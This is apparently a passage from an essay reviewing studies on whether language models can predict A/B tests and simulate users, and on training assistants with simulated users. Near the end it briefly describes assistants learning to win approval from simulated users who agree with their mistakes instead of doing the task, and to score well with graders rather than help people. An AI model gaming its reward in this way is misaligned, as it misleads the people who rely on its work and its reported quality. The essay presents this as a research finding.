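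A plausible reason experts are better at this than at predicting A/B tests is that they can often see why a button is confusing by looking at it. To predict whether a clearer button will raise sales, they would also have to know how many customers noticed the old one and how many of those cared.

### How much is more user data worth?

Even if designers predict badly what users want, more user data may do little to raise a company's market share. Web search is a good test because Google handles far more searches than Bing and sees far more clicks. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how additional data improves results. They concluded that giving Microsoft all of Google's data on searches and clicks "may have a limited effect on market shares". By comparison, they estimated that correcting people's beliefs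 about Bing and making it easier to switch would raise its share by 15 percentage points.

This is evidence against the idea that a company with more users always pulls further ahead. It is weaker evidence about a laboratory with no users, because Bing already had years of logs, and a search engine learns more from the first thousand people who search for something than from the next thousand. Market share is also an indirect measure of quality, since people may not notice better results or may stay with Google out of habit.

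The experiment, on Americans using desktop computers, showed how badly people predict their own preferences. The researchers paid Google users to try Bing, and these users came to think better of it. Many chose to keep it. In a summary for ProMarket, the researchers say that Google's results are better but that consumers overestimate the difference. A developer who had only asked these people which search engine they liked would have got a misleading answer.

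But watching what people do can also mislead. When Allcott and colleagues switched other Google users' default to Bing, many never switched back, apparently because they weren't paying attention. Cursor's count of kept edits probably has the same weakness.

### Can language models predict the results?

Language models are trained on text about far more people than any designer has met, so they might predict people's reactions better. The most encouraging evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give people different texts and compare their answers. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments, which measured 469 effects on representative samples of Americans, for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026). They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer as various Americans would after reading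 each text, then compared its answers between texts to predict each effect. These predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

An earlier version of this work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the real ones, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. Memorized results don't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. The correlation was also lower in a second collection of 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects, though expert forecasters did no better there.

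Newer models can forecast how large a treatment's effect will be without simulating anybody. Vivalt (2026, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*) gave models the plans that economists register before a trial and asked them how large each effect would be. For 21 papers released after the training data for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended, half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. For men's heights, 0.053 standard deviations is about 4 millimetres.

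That accuracy is partly due to most treatments having very little effect, so always predicting zero would also come close. Squared errors give a fairer comparison. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Astra's error was thus nearly 50% lower than that of always predicting zero, or about 60% lower once Vivalt subtracted the noise in the trials. GPT-5.1, an older model, scored 0.030 on the same questions.

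Vivalt tried to make sure the models were predicting results rather than remembering them. The models had no access to the web and were told to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the sample, but did recognise results from papers that Vivalt had dropped because the findings were already public. For most of the models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

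### Predicting A/B tests

Product changes are harder to predict, because their effects are small and customers hardly notice many of them. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of new visual designs at 50 online shops that use Shopify. For each shop, 600 simulated shoppers browsed the old and new versions in a real web browser. In 77% of shops the simulation correctly predicted whether real shoppers would add products to their carts more or less often. The predicted and real changes had a correlation of 0.55.

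The simulated shoppers had profiles built from records of each shop's visitors. The team kept these records separate from the visits in the test so that the results could not leak into the profiles. Without profiles, the simulated shoppers had only a product to look for and some advice on when to buy, and accuracy fell to 44% and the correlation to 0.02. Li and colleagues did not test profiles made up by a model, so these results do not show that prediction requires records of real users.

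The records used to simulate users don't have to come from the company's own customers, judging by *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026). An Amazon team simulated 40 marketing tests, half measured by clicks and half by subscriptions. Simulations using profiles of the platform's own customers correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75% of the click tests and 80% of the subscription tests. Profiles built from public shopping records scored 70% and 90%, and profiles built from a social survey scored 60% and 75%. With only 20 tests of each kind, these differences could easily be chance.

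Those scores are probably too high. Benomar and colleagues left out tests with unclear results and chose the best of four ways of asking the question using the same 40 tests. The choice mattered, because asking about each version separately gave scores of only 40% to 45%.

Another Amazon paper shows that a score like this can mean little. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past marketing tests, pairing each of 1,000 simulated customers with a real one who had taken part. The simulations predicted the direction of the result correctly 70% of the time. But always predicting an improvement would have scored 57%, and the real tests were so noisy that running one again would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% score is not clear evidence that the simulation captured anything specific to the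 individual tests. They don't discuss whether the model's training data could have included the results, though companies seldom publish such results.

The simulated customers also reacted far too strongly, with an average error several times the size of a typical real effect. Hut and Masoero put this down to a mismatch between how models represent decisions and how people behave when little is at stake. Adjusting the simulation to match customers' behaviour before each test removed most of the excess, but that requires data from real customers.

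Models can also underestimate the size of an effect. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) applied a model to the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline tests from a news site. The model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people, even though it may well have read about those tests in training. The Spotify team could correct this using human results, but they point out that nobody can confirm such a correction for a new kind of change without testing that change on people.

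In the largest of these comparisons, Dooskin showed Google's Gemini 3 Flash screenshots from 330 tests and asked which version had won. Its agreement with the recorded winners was slightly better than chance (kappa 0.14). On the half of the tests with statistically significant results, kappa was 0.11, which could be luck. The model agreed more often with the unreliable results, which suggests that its choices reflected the same ideas about good pages as those held by the people who had named the winners. A larger Google model did no better. In a follow-up on new tests, Gemini 3 Flash's 33 most confident answers did slightly worse than chance, although its confident answers had seemed more accurate in the original tests.

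These A/B studies mostly used models from 2025, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones would do somewhat better. Choosing the version of a simulation that best reproduces people's ordinary answers can make its predictions of a change's effect worse. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), giving the models a few sample answers increased the error in the predicted effect in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome, in the worst case from 16.4 to 36.7 percentage points. A developer relying only on the simulation wouldn't have noticed, because measuring the error requires data from people who have experienced the change.

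Even an imperfect prediction could save a company a lot of testing. Suppose 10 of its 100 ideas would work, and a model predicts whether each idea will work with 77% accuracy, as in Shopify's shops. The model would select about 8 of the good ideas and 21 of the others. The company could then run about 28 live tests instead of 100, and 27% of them would succeed instead of 10%. It would lose about two good ideas, and it would still need users to find the 8 good ones among those selected.

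## How closely do simulated users behave like people?

A simulated customer has to react only once to help predict the result of an A/B test, but a simulated user that trains or tests an assistant has to keep up a whole conversation. Everything the simulated user writes affects what the assistant does next. A role-played user is usually given a goal, some facts to reveal, a manner, and a rule for when to stop.

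τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, follows this recipe. (An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as changing an order.) Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, give the instructions for one of its tasks. A model plays Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size, backlit, clicky keyboard, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The facts are his name, postcode and order number. His manner takes up one sentence: he is detail-oriented and wants to settle everything in one go. General rules tell the model to reveal its information gradually and invent nothing, and it sends a stop signal only once it has reached its goal. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that such a customer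 can't decide against the exchange.

The agent can look up and change records in the shop's database, and it must follow the shop's rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. If it sends Rossi a keyboard without a backlight, it fails, even if he sounds pleased. In a later version, *τ²-Bench*, the simulated user can also act on a system it shares with the agent, for example by restarting a phone.

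### The same tasks with 451 people

Researchers can replace the simulated customer in τ-bench with a person and leave the rest unchanged. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to act out the benchmark's 165 shop and airline tasks. Three separate groups of participants each went through all the tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2, as did each of 31 simulated users. The participants also rated the agent in a survey, and models rated the same conversations.

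The results go into a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. The table shows the scores of the best simulator, the open Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1, alongside those the three groups of people got when Zhou and colleagues compared the groups with each other.

| Component | What it compares | Between people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
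| Information | How much detail, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, hedging, certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, blame, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | Agent's success on easier and harder tasks | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four scores come from the Dice coefficient, which compares how much two groups do something. If M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate,

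Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o used words such as "please" and "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns, while people used them in 15.3%. Its score is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, whereas equal rates would score 100. The formula compares only averages, so a simulator could score 100 by being polite in 15.3% of turns in every conversation, even if some real customers were very polite and others were curt.

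Over 40% of DeepSeek's shortfall comes from style, and almost a quarter from its ratings. Some aspects of style affect how hard the agent has to work. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. One person who was returning an air purifier identified himself as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o did the same task in three turns, using complete sentences. Simulated users also tended to give all their details near the start, so the agent seldom had to work out what was missing.

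They rarely pushed back. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and moved on to another request. Over all the tasks, it changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. (These counts cover every turn. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the agent had just made a mistake.)

The models also rated the experience more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%. Its ratings of whether the agent had finished the task were slightly lower than people's.

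The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%, which is why Zhou and colleagues say simulation puts the agent in "easy mode". But people thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. Some of these people had probably reached an acceptable solution that the benchmark didn't allow for. Others may not have known that anything was wrong, like the customers in Kongsilp's tests who thanked the model for cancellations it never made.

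More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 also scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT family was the exception, with scores of 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

Training a model specifically to simulate users didn't help either. UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues trained on WildChat logs, scored 62.0. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers per turn as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It is a small model and wasn't trained for customer service.

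Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct a simulator's behavior by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested one prompt on 50 tasks, and a better prompt may exist.

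### Four countries and two dialects

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model that played the customer, on all 115 of τ-bench's shop tasks. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. That 9-point difference could easily be larger than the difference between two competing agents.

They then gave 18 of those tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, after removing names and personality from the instructions. On these tasks, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with Americans and 50% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer. The gap is small partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the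 simulated customer, its success rate with Americans was 39.0%.

The error on the hardest tasks is probably smaller than it looks. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with the simulated customer and classed it as "hardest" if it failed every time. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs. If all true success rates are equally likely to begin with, tasks that fail all five runs have an average true rate of about 14%, which would account for nearly half of the error. The error on the moderately hard tasks changes less, because the same calculation only lowers their estimated success rate from 60% to 57%.

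The American average also combines groups with different results. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was almost 19 points. The simulated customer matched AAVE speakers much less closely, with an average error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. Among younger adults, it matched Indian participants as poorly as AAVE speakers. A developer who tested only with this simulator would not learn that the agent serves some customers worse than others.

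Changing the simulator's instructions made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, it matched Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American English more closely, but Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English less closely. Giving it a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya. The study had only 18 tasks and about 40 people in most groups, so some of these differences are likely to be noise.

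Both studies found GPT-4o far too polite, but they disagree on whether it writes too much. Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulator and people wrote about the same number of words per turn, while Zhou and colleagues call simulators too verbose. Both may be right, since a customer who mixes three-word replies with long explanations can have the same average as one who always writes a full sentence.

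The more important difference between the studies is in how accurately GPT-4o reproduced the agent's success rate with people. Its average error was 15.1 points for Americans in Seshadri and colleagues' study and 9.6 in Zhou and colleagues'. The agents and tasks were different, and Zhou and colleagues judged the difficulty of each task from all their simulators together, which is less noisy than using five runs of one. They also calculated the same error between their groups of people, which was 8.1 points, so GPT-4o estimated a group's success rates almost as well as another group of people would have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet equalled the human figure although its overall index of 60.3 was among the lowest, so a simulator can evidently get the success rate about right while behaving little like a customer.

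### Customers who can walk away

The participants in both studies were themselves acting. Someone instructed to return an air purifier, for example, didn't own one and lost nothing if the return failed. Zhou and colleagues also discarded conversations that GPT-5 judged to be badly acted, which may have removed some human behaviour that was odd but real. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

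Chen instead used 2,790 sales conversations between a language model and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the customer's profile and the real conversation up to some point, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

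The simulated messages matched the real ones closely for customers who eventually paid, but less closely for those who didn't. Real customers who didn't pay said they were busy and went quiet, while simulated ones asked about the price. These customers showed resistance in 25.1% of the real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones, and seemed to be weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

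Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient cut its average error to about a fifth. The contrast between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, though, because the simulated buyers were now too reluctant. Chen concludes that the prompt is not the only problem. That conclusion may be too strong, because nothing given to the simulator showed who would eventually buy, and some of what decided that was never in the conversation. Even a perfect simulator would seem too keen compared with customers who later left, and too reluctant compared with those who later bought.

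### What a profile leaves out

Writing the missing information into the profile is difficult, as Lin and Tomlin (2025) explain in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* Two people may both say they know how singular value decomposition (SVD, a technique in linear algebra) works, though one has a vague picture of it and the other has a mistaken assumption that only a good tutor would uncover. A model given only that statement may play the average person who says it.

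Intentions are no easier to simulate, because people often discover them partway through a task. In one of Lin and Tomlin's examples, someone booking a hotel remembers wanting a gym only when they see one advertised. A simulated guest may ask for a gym immediately if its profile mentions one, but otherwise a gym may never affect its choice.

The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes a simulated shopper told to find the best entry-level espresso machine. The simulated shopper accepts any reasonable suggestion, whereas a real buyer imagines cleaning the machine every week or contacting support for a spare part, and looks for alternatives. Telling the simulated shopper to be persistent makes it stubborn without giving it a reason to be.

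Models also have difficulty following instructions to act as if they know less than they do. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), two Gemini models played school pupils taking a reading test. Real pupils' scores varied widely, but both models got almost everything right. The more capable model's scores varied even less than the other's.

Lin and Tomlin suggest giving the simulator only a vague idea of its preferences and letting it compare options as they come up. They also want richer records of real people. A company whose customers use its product repeatedly has an advantage in collecting these. But Lin and Tomlin also suggest having students explain their thinking as they solve problems, which requires only volunteers.

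A Stanford team working on a simulator called HumanLM tried to use less human data. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe training two models to reply to Reddit posts as users would, one on about 10,000 replies by real people and the other on 10,000 written by a language model. Both models were trained with the same algorithm and amount of computing, and were rewarded according to how closely their replies resembled those in the data. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic replies but barely moved for the one trained on real replies.

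People's replies were far more varied than the models'. In reply to a post asking whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, language models agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. People also mocked the poster or analysed why Reddit was becoming political. Wu and Khatua then measured how well Qwen3-8B could predict the replies. It predicted replies by GPT-4o-mini, a model from a different company, about as well as its own, but people's replies much less well.

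The training hardly worked on real replies, so this doesn't show that they make a better simulator. They were also a hard target, because dozens of replies to a post may be plausible and the reward favours the one that a particular stranger wrote. But a developer with only synthetic data would have thought the method was working. The team went on to collect real data, yet one of its models, HumanLM-opinion, came last of the 31 in Zhou and colleagues' study, with a score of 46.9. Learning how people express opinions therefore seems to be poor preparation for playing a customer.

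### Newer simulators

The newest models that played customers in the two τ-bench studies included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the best models of late 2026, but later tests find many of the same faults. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent across 375 tasks and changed only the simulated user, which shifted the average score by 15.2 points. The simulated users' most common fault was again that they gave information before the agent asked for it. This saved the agent about one tool call per successful task but had little effect on the score, so early disclosure may explain less of the "easy mode" than Zhou and colleagues suppose.

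In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; a different Zhou) compared six simulators with people working on their own projects. They used 351 real sessions in which people had an agent build things such as apps, games and designs. For several simulators, including ones based on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, they wrote a profile of each person from the session. The simulator then took that person's place with a new agent.

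When Terra simulated a person who had asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel, it called the result "perfect" both when one agent delivered the images and when another delivered only text to paste into an image generator. Terra also did part of the agent's job. One real user complained that a program wasn't updating, while Terra, in the same role, named the faulty line and proposed a fix. Its messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as people's did.

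The User-Sim Index is poor at catching this kind of leniency. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told some simulated users to approve broken work, then checked whether various measures scored them lower. The behavioural part of the index ranked a group of normal simulated users above a group of lenient ones only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own measure ranked the normal group higher every time, but did no better than guessing when only half of the other group was lenient.

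Trained simulators have improved, at least on their developers' tests. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes two small models trained to play users. The smaller one beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 at matching human reference conversations. The larger one came last of the six in Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' comparison, though it was at a disadvantage there because it saw only the agent's messages and not the files.

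No simulator was best at everything. Sonnet 5 came closest to people's overall patterns of behaviour, and Terra stuck most closely to each person's goals and character. But when the simulators' reactions were used to rank nine agents, an older method with GPT-5 mini playing the user came closest to the ranking from real users. It put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for Sonnet 5. Guessing would get 18, and with so few agents a difference of four pairs could be luck.

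## Does training with simulated users make a model better for real ones?

Training with a simulated user may help an assistant even if the simulated user doesn't behave much like a person. Suh and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user, and having people compare the results.

They made four simulated users from one model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. Three of them role-played. The simplest wrote every message itself, the second opened with a real person's first message from WildChat, and the third did the same and took on a random character for each conversation. One character was in a hurry and told the assistant to stop explaining, and another mistyped about one word in five.

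The fourth, a log-trained user, learned from about 269,000 WildChat conversations using the same method as UserLM, the 2025 simulator from Naous and colleagues. It also opened each practice conversation with a real first message.

The assistant was a Qwen2.5 model with only 3 billion parameters. At each training step, it held five separate conversations about each of 64 goals. The graders scored every conversation, and the algorithm compared it with the other four about the same goal. If R is a conversation's score, μ the average of the five scores and σ their standard deviation, the training signal is

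A = (R − μ) / σ.

Suppose the five conversations score 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The average is 6.4 and the standard deviation is about 1, so A is about 1.6 for the best conversation and −1.4 for the worst. Training makes the assistant's replies in the best conversation more likely and its replies in the worst less likely. All five conversations had to involve the same character, because otherwise the assistant would be marked down for meeting an impatient character. A full run took about 100,000 conversations and three days on eight processors.

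### What 283 people preferred

For the test with people, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants online and asked them to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better reply and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns.

The assistant trained with the simplest role-played user won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, counting ties as half a win. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so people showed no reliable preference between the two. The assistant trained with a simulated user that had itself been trained on logs won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-played user. One participant found this assistant's writing "more personal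 and natural". Some who preferred the untrained assistant wanted shorter responses.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of log training, because the simplest role-player generated its own opening messages while the log-trained simulated user started with real ones. The people in the study never used an assistant trained with either of the better role-players.

WildBench, a collection of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, helps separate the two effects. An assistant writes only the last reply in each conversation, and three language models that took no part in the training check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the simplest role-player, 56.6% with real opening messages, 57.7% with characters as well, and 61.5% with the log-trained user.

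Of the 10.4-point gain, the simplest role-player provided 2.5 points, real opening messages added 3.0, characters added 1.1 (which could be chance), and log training added the last 3.8. People's first messages contributed almost as much as a realistic continuation of the conversation. A company couldn't get these messages by reasoning alone, but it could collect them from a public log, or from a form that asks people what they want help with, long before it had a working product.

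In direct comparisons on WildBench, the assistant trained with the log-trained user won 68.4% of the time against the untrained assistant and 58.5% against the one trained with the best role-player. Its advantage over the assistant trained with the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, followed by role-playing games and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which is plausible for requests with one correct answer. But a checklist for a single reply may miss mistakes that Cursor's users correct, such as changing more code than they wanted.

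A developer with the same logs could have done nearly as well without simulating users. When Suh and colleagues trained the assistant to write the next reply in old WildChat conversations, it met 61.0% of the requirements on WildBench, about the same as the assistant trained with the log-trained simulated user. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for one reply to a real conversation. In whole conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the log-trained user scored higher, but only by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100.

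### Practice with one user, test with another

Suh and colleagues also paired each trained assistant with simulated users it had not practised with. The table gives some average scores out of 100. The "later" user is a second log-trained model, which learned from WildChat conversations collected after those used in training.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with varied role-player | Trained with log-trained user |
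|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Varied role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Log-trained user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Later log-trained user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the simplest role-player. A developer who used only that simulator for both training and testing would have seen a 20-point improvement and no reason to try another. When tested with the log-trained user, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player falls almost 10 points behind. The assistant trained with the log-trained user also did best with role-players not used in its training.

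Test scores exaggerate the improvement even when the simulated user is realistic. When tested with the simulated user trained on logs, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, yet people had no preference between the two. The tests used the same graders as the training, so the assistant had probably learned to score well with those graders as well as to please the user. Testing with several simulators seems to rank assistants correctly, but it doesn't show how much of a difference people will notice.

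The difference was clearer in longer conversations. When tested with the log-trained user, both the assistant trained with it and the one trained with a role-player did worse as the conversation went on, but the second declined faster. When tested with the role-player, neither declined much. The role-player's follow-ups were tidy, so the assistant trained with it had little practice with harder ones.

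The results for the later log-trained user suggest that old logs remain useful for a while. The training conversations, from 2023 and 2024, involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while most of the later ones involved GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. The assistant trained on the older behaviour still did no worse with the later user. However, that user was also a model, and its goals in the test came from the older conversations. The test therefore covered changes in how people write to assistants but not in what they ask for.

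### Bigger simulators

The weakness of the models playing them doesn't seem to be the only reason role-played users fail. Suh and colleagues tried the varied role-player with two newer models, Qwen3 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and neither closed the gap. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original. The assistant trained with the larger Qwen3 beat the one trained with the smaller by 53.3% to 46.7%, just outside the margin of error, so size may help a little.

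Simulated users trained on logs improved more with size. Assistants trained with the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, with most of the gain coming between 14 and 32 billion. A larger model trained on the same logs can reproduce more of their variety, whereas a larger role-player mainly writes more fluently, and the simulated users were already fluent enough.

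Models of 32 billion parameters are small by the standards of late 2026, so a leading model might still make a good role-player. More recently, *MIMESIS* trained agents in eight environments, using either GPT-5.5 as the user or a 9-billion-parameter simulator that had learned partly from human conversations. The agents trained with the small simulator did better with all nine of the other models that played users in the test. Human data still gave an advantage over a much more capable role-player, though the small simulator had also been trained to show 13 realistic kinds of behaviour at suitable moments. The test users were all models, so the result measures transfer to other simulators rather than to people.

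The assistants in Suh and colleagues' study were even smaller than the simulators. When Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, training with the log-trained user raised its WildBench score from 33.5% to 42.9%. This 9.4-point gain is close to the larger assistant's 10.4, so the benefit did not shrink as the assistant got better, at least over this narrow range. A leading model that already copes with vague and impatient users might have much less to learn from them.

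Simulated users trained on chat logs could also respond unrealistically to a capable assistant. They learned from people's responses to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an assistant that changes during training will eventually write things unlike anything in those logs. If unrealistic responses raise its score, the assistant will learn through reinforcement learning to elicit them. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a version of this risk in which simulated users agree with the assistant's mistakes and the assistant learns to seek their approval instead of doing the task.

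Suh and colleagues suggest simulating only a few turns at a time, starting from different points in real conversations, so that errors have less time to build up. But an assistant trained on short stretches may never learn to ask a question that helps only much later. The researchers also suggest collecting some new human conversations as the assistant improves and retraining the simulator on them. A developer would then need people only occasionally, rather than for every practice conversation.

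### When role-play worked

The strongest evidence for role-played users comes from Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, who trained Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to work with people over several turns. GPT-4o-mini played the user. To score a possible reply, the researchers let the simulated conversation run on for a few turns and judged where it led. Their score for a conversation was

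R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement.

The task score compares the final result with a correct answer or a reference document. The length term penalises the assistant for giving people too much to read, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original Llama writes one that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about details such as which splitting method to use. A grader that sees only the first reply rates Llama's higher because it looks more complete. When the score includes the next two or three turns, the question scores higher because the user's answer leads to the right function.

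In the test with people, 201 participants each wrote a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original Llama, or Llama with an instruction to ask follow-up questions. According to Wu and colleagues, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Of its users, 56.9% gave their document a 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original. People who used Llama with the instruction took the longest, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions. Training seems to have taught the model when a question is worth asking, which the instruction alone did not do.

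This looks like the opposite of what Suh and colleagues found, even though they took the instructions for their simplest role-player from Wu and colleagues and followed a similar procedure with people. The difference therefore can't come from the instructions, but it might come from the role-playing model, the assistant or the reward.

The most likely reason is that the studies rewarded different things. Suh and colleagues rewarded general helpfulness and did not penalise length. Wu and colleagues rewarded a particular habit that Llama lacked, and a role-player is well suited to teaching it because it is instructed to withhold information until the assistant asks. After training on coding conversations, the model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions in a separate test, up from 16%. But it also asked for clarification more often when none was needed, and answered only 72%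 of clear questions directly, down from 90%. This resembles Composer's habit of asking too many questions, but is milder.

How people compared the assistants may also matter. Wu and colleagues' participants rated a whole session with one assistant, while Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn, which could favour a complete draft over a question whose benefit comes later. A small improvement in general quality is also harder to notice than a change from an assistant that agrees with everything to one that asks about the story the user is writing.

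So role-play can make an assistant better for people when the developer already knows which behaviour it lacks. CollabLLM didn't test a simulated user trained on logs, which might have worked even better. It also used some human material, since the goals for the writing practice came from 100 articles that people published on Medium.

The simulated user may also be able to supply the reward. Naous and colleagues (2026) used simulators that write a private rating before each message, and trained a small assistant with those ratings as the reward. It met more of WildBench's requirements than assistants whose reward came from a separate grader, and the training took much less computing. But they did not test the assistant with real people, and using the simulator's ratings as the reward gives the assistant one more thing to exploit.

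### Easier with people than with a model

A second positive result is much weaker than it first appears. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight practice environments in which an agent has to get something from a user. For example, the agent must guess what the user is thinking of, plan a trip around the user's tastes, or uncover the twist in a mysterious story. Qwen3-32B played the user during training, but fixed rules determined most of the rewards. The agents had first trained on about 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both parts.

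When GPT-4o played the user in the test, training raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's average score from 0.29 to 0.53. The 8-billion-parameter agent reached 0.57, higher than GPT-4o's own score of 0.44 as an agent. The agents also improved in environments they had not trained in, and the gains from training with a cheap simulated user carried over to a stronger one.

The researchers then had five doctoral students in computer science play the user in the guessing game and the story game. Their job was to judge the agent's questions without giving away the answer. The smaller agent solved about 32 of the 41 guessing games with the students. With GPT-4o as the user, it solved 25, and the untrained model solved 20. Replacing GPT-4o with people helped more than the training had. GPT-4o mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", but the students sometimes gave hints, for example that an event had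 happened in the past but not that long ago.

Qian and colleagues take the hints as a sign that people treat an agent as a partner. They may be right, but they did not test an untrained agent with the students, so it is unclear how much of the score came from the training. Real customers in the τ-bench studies were harder to deal with than simulated ones, while these students were easier. Whether simulated practice is too easy or too hard evidently depends on the users and what they are trying to do.

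### Why an unconvincing user can still be useful

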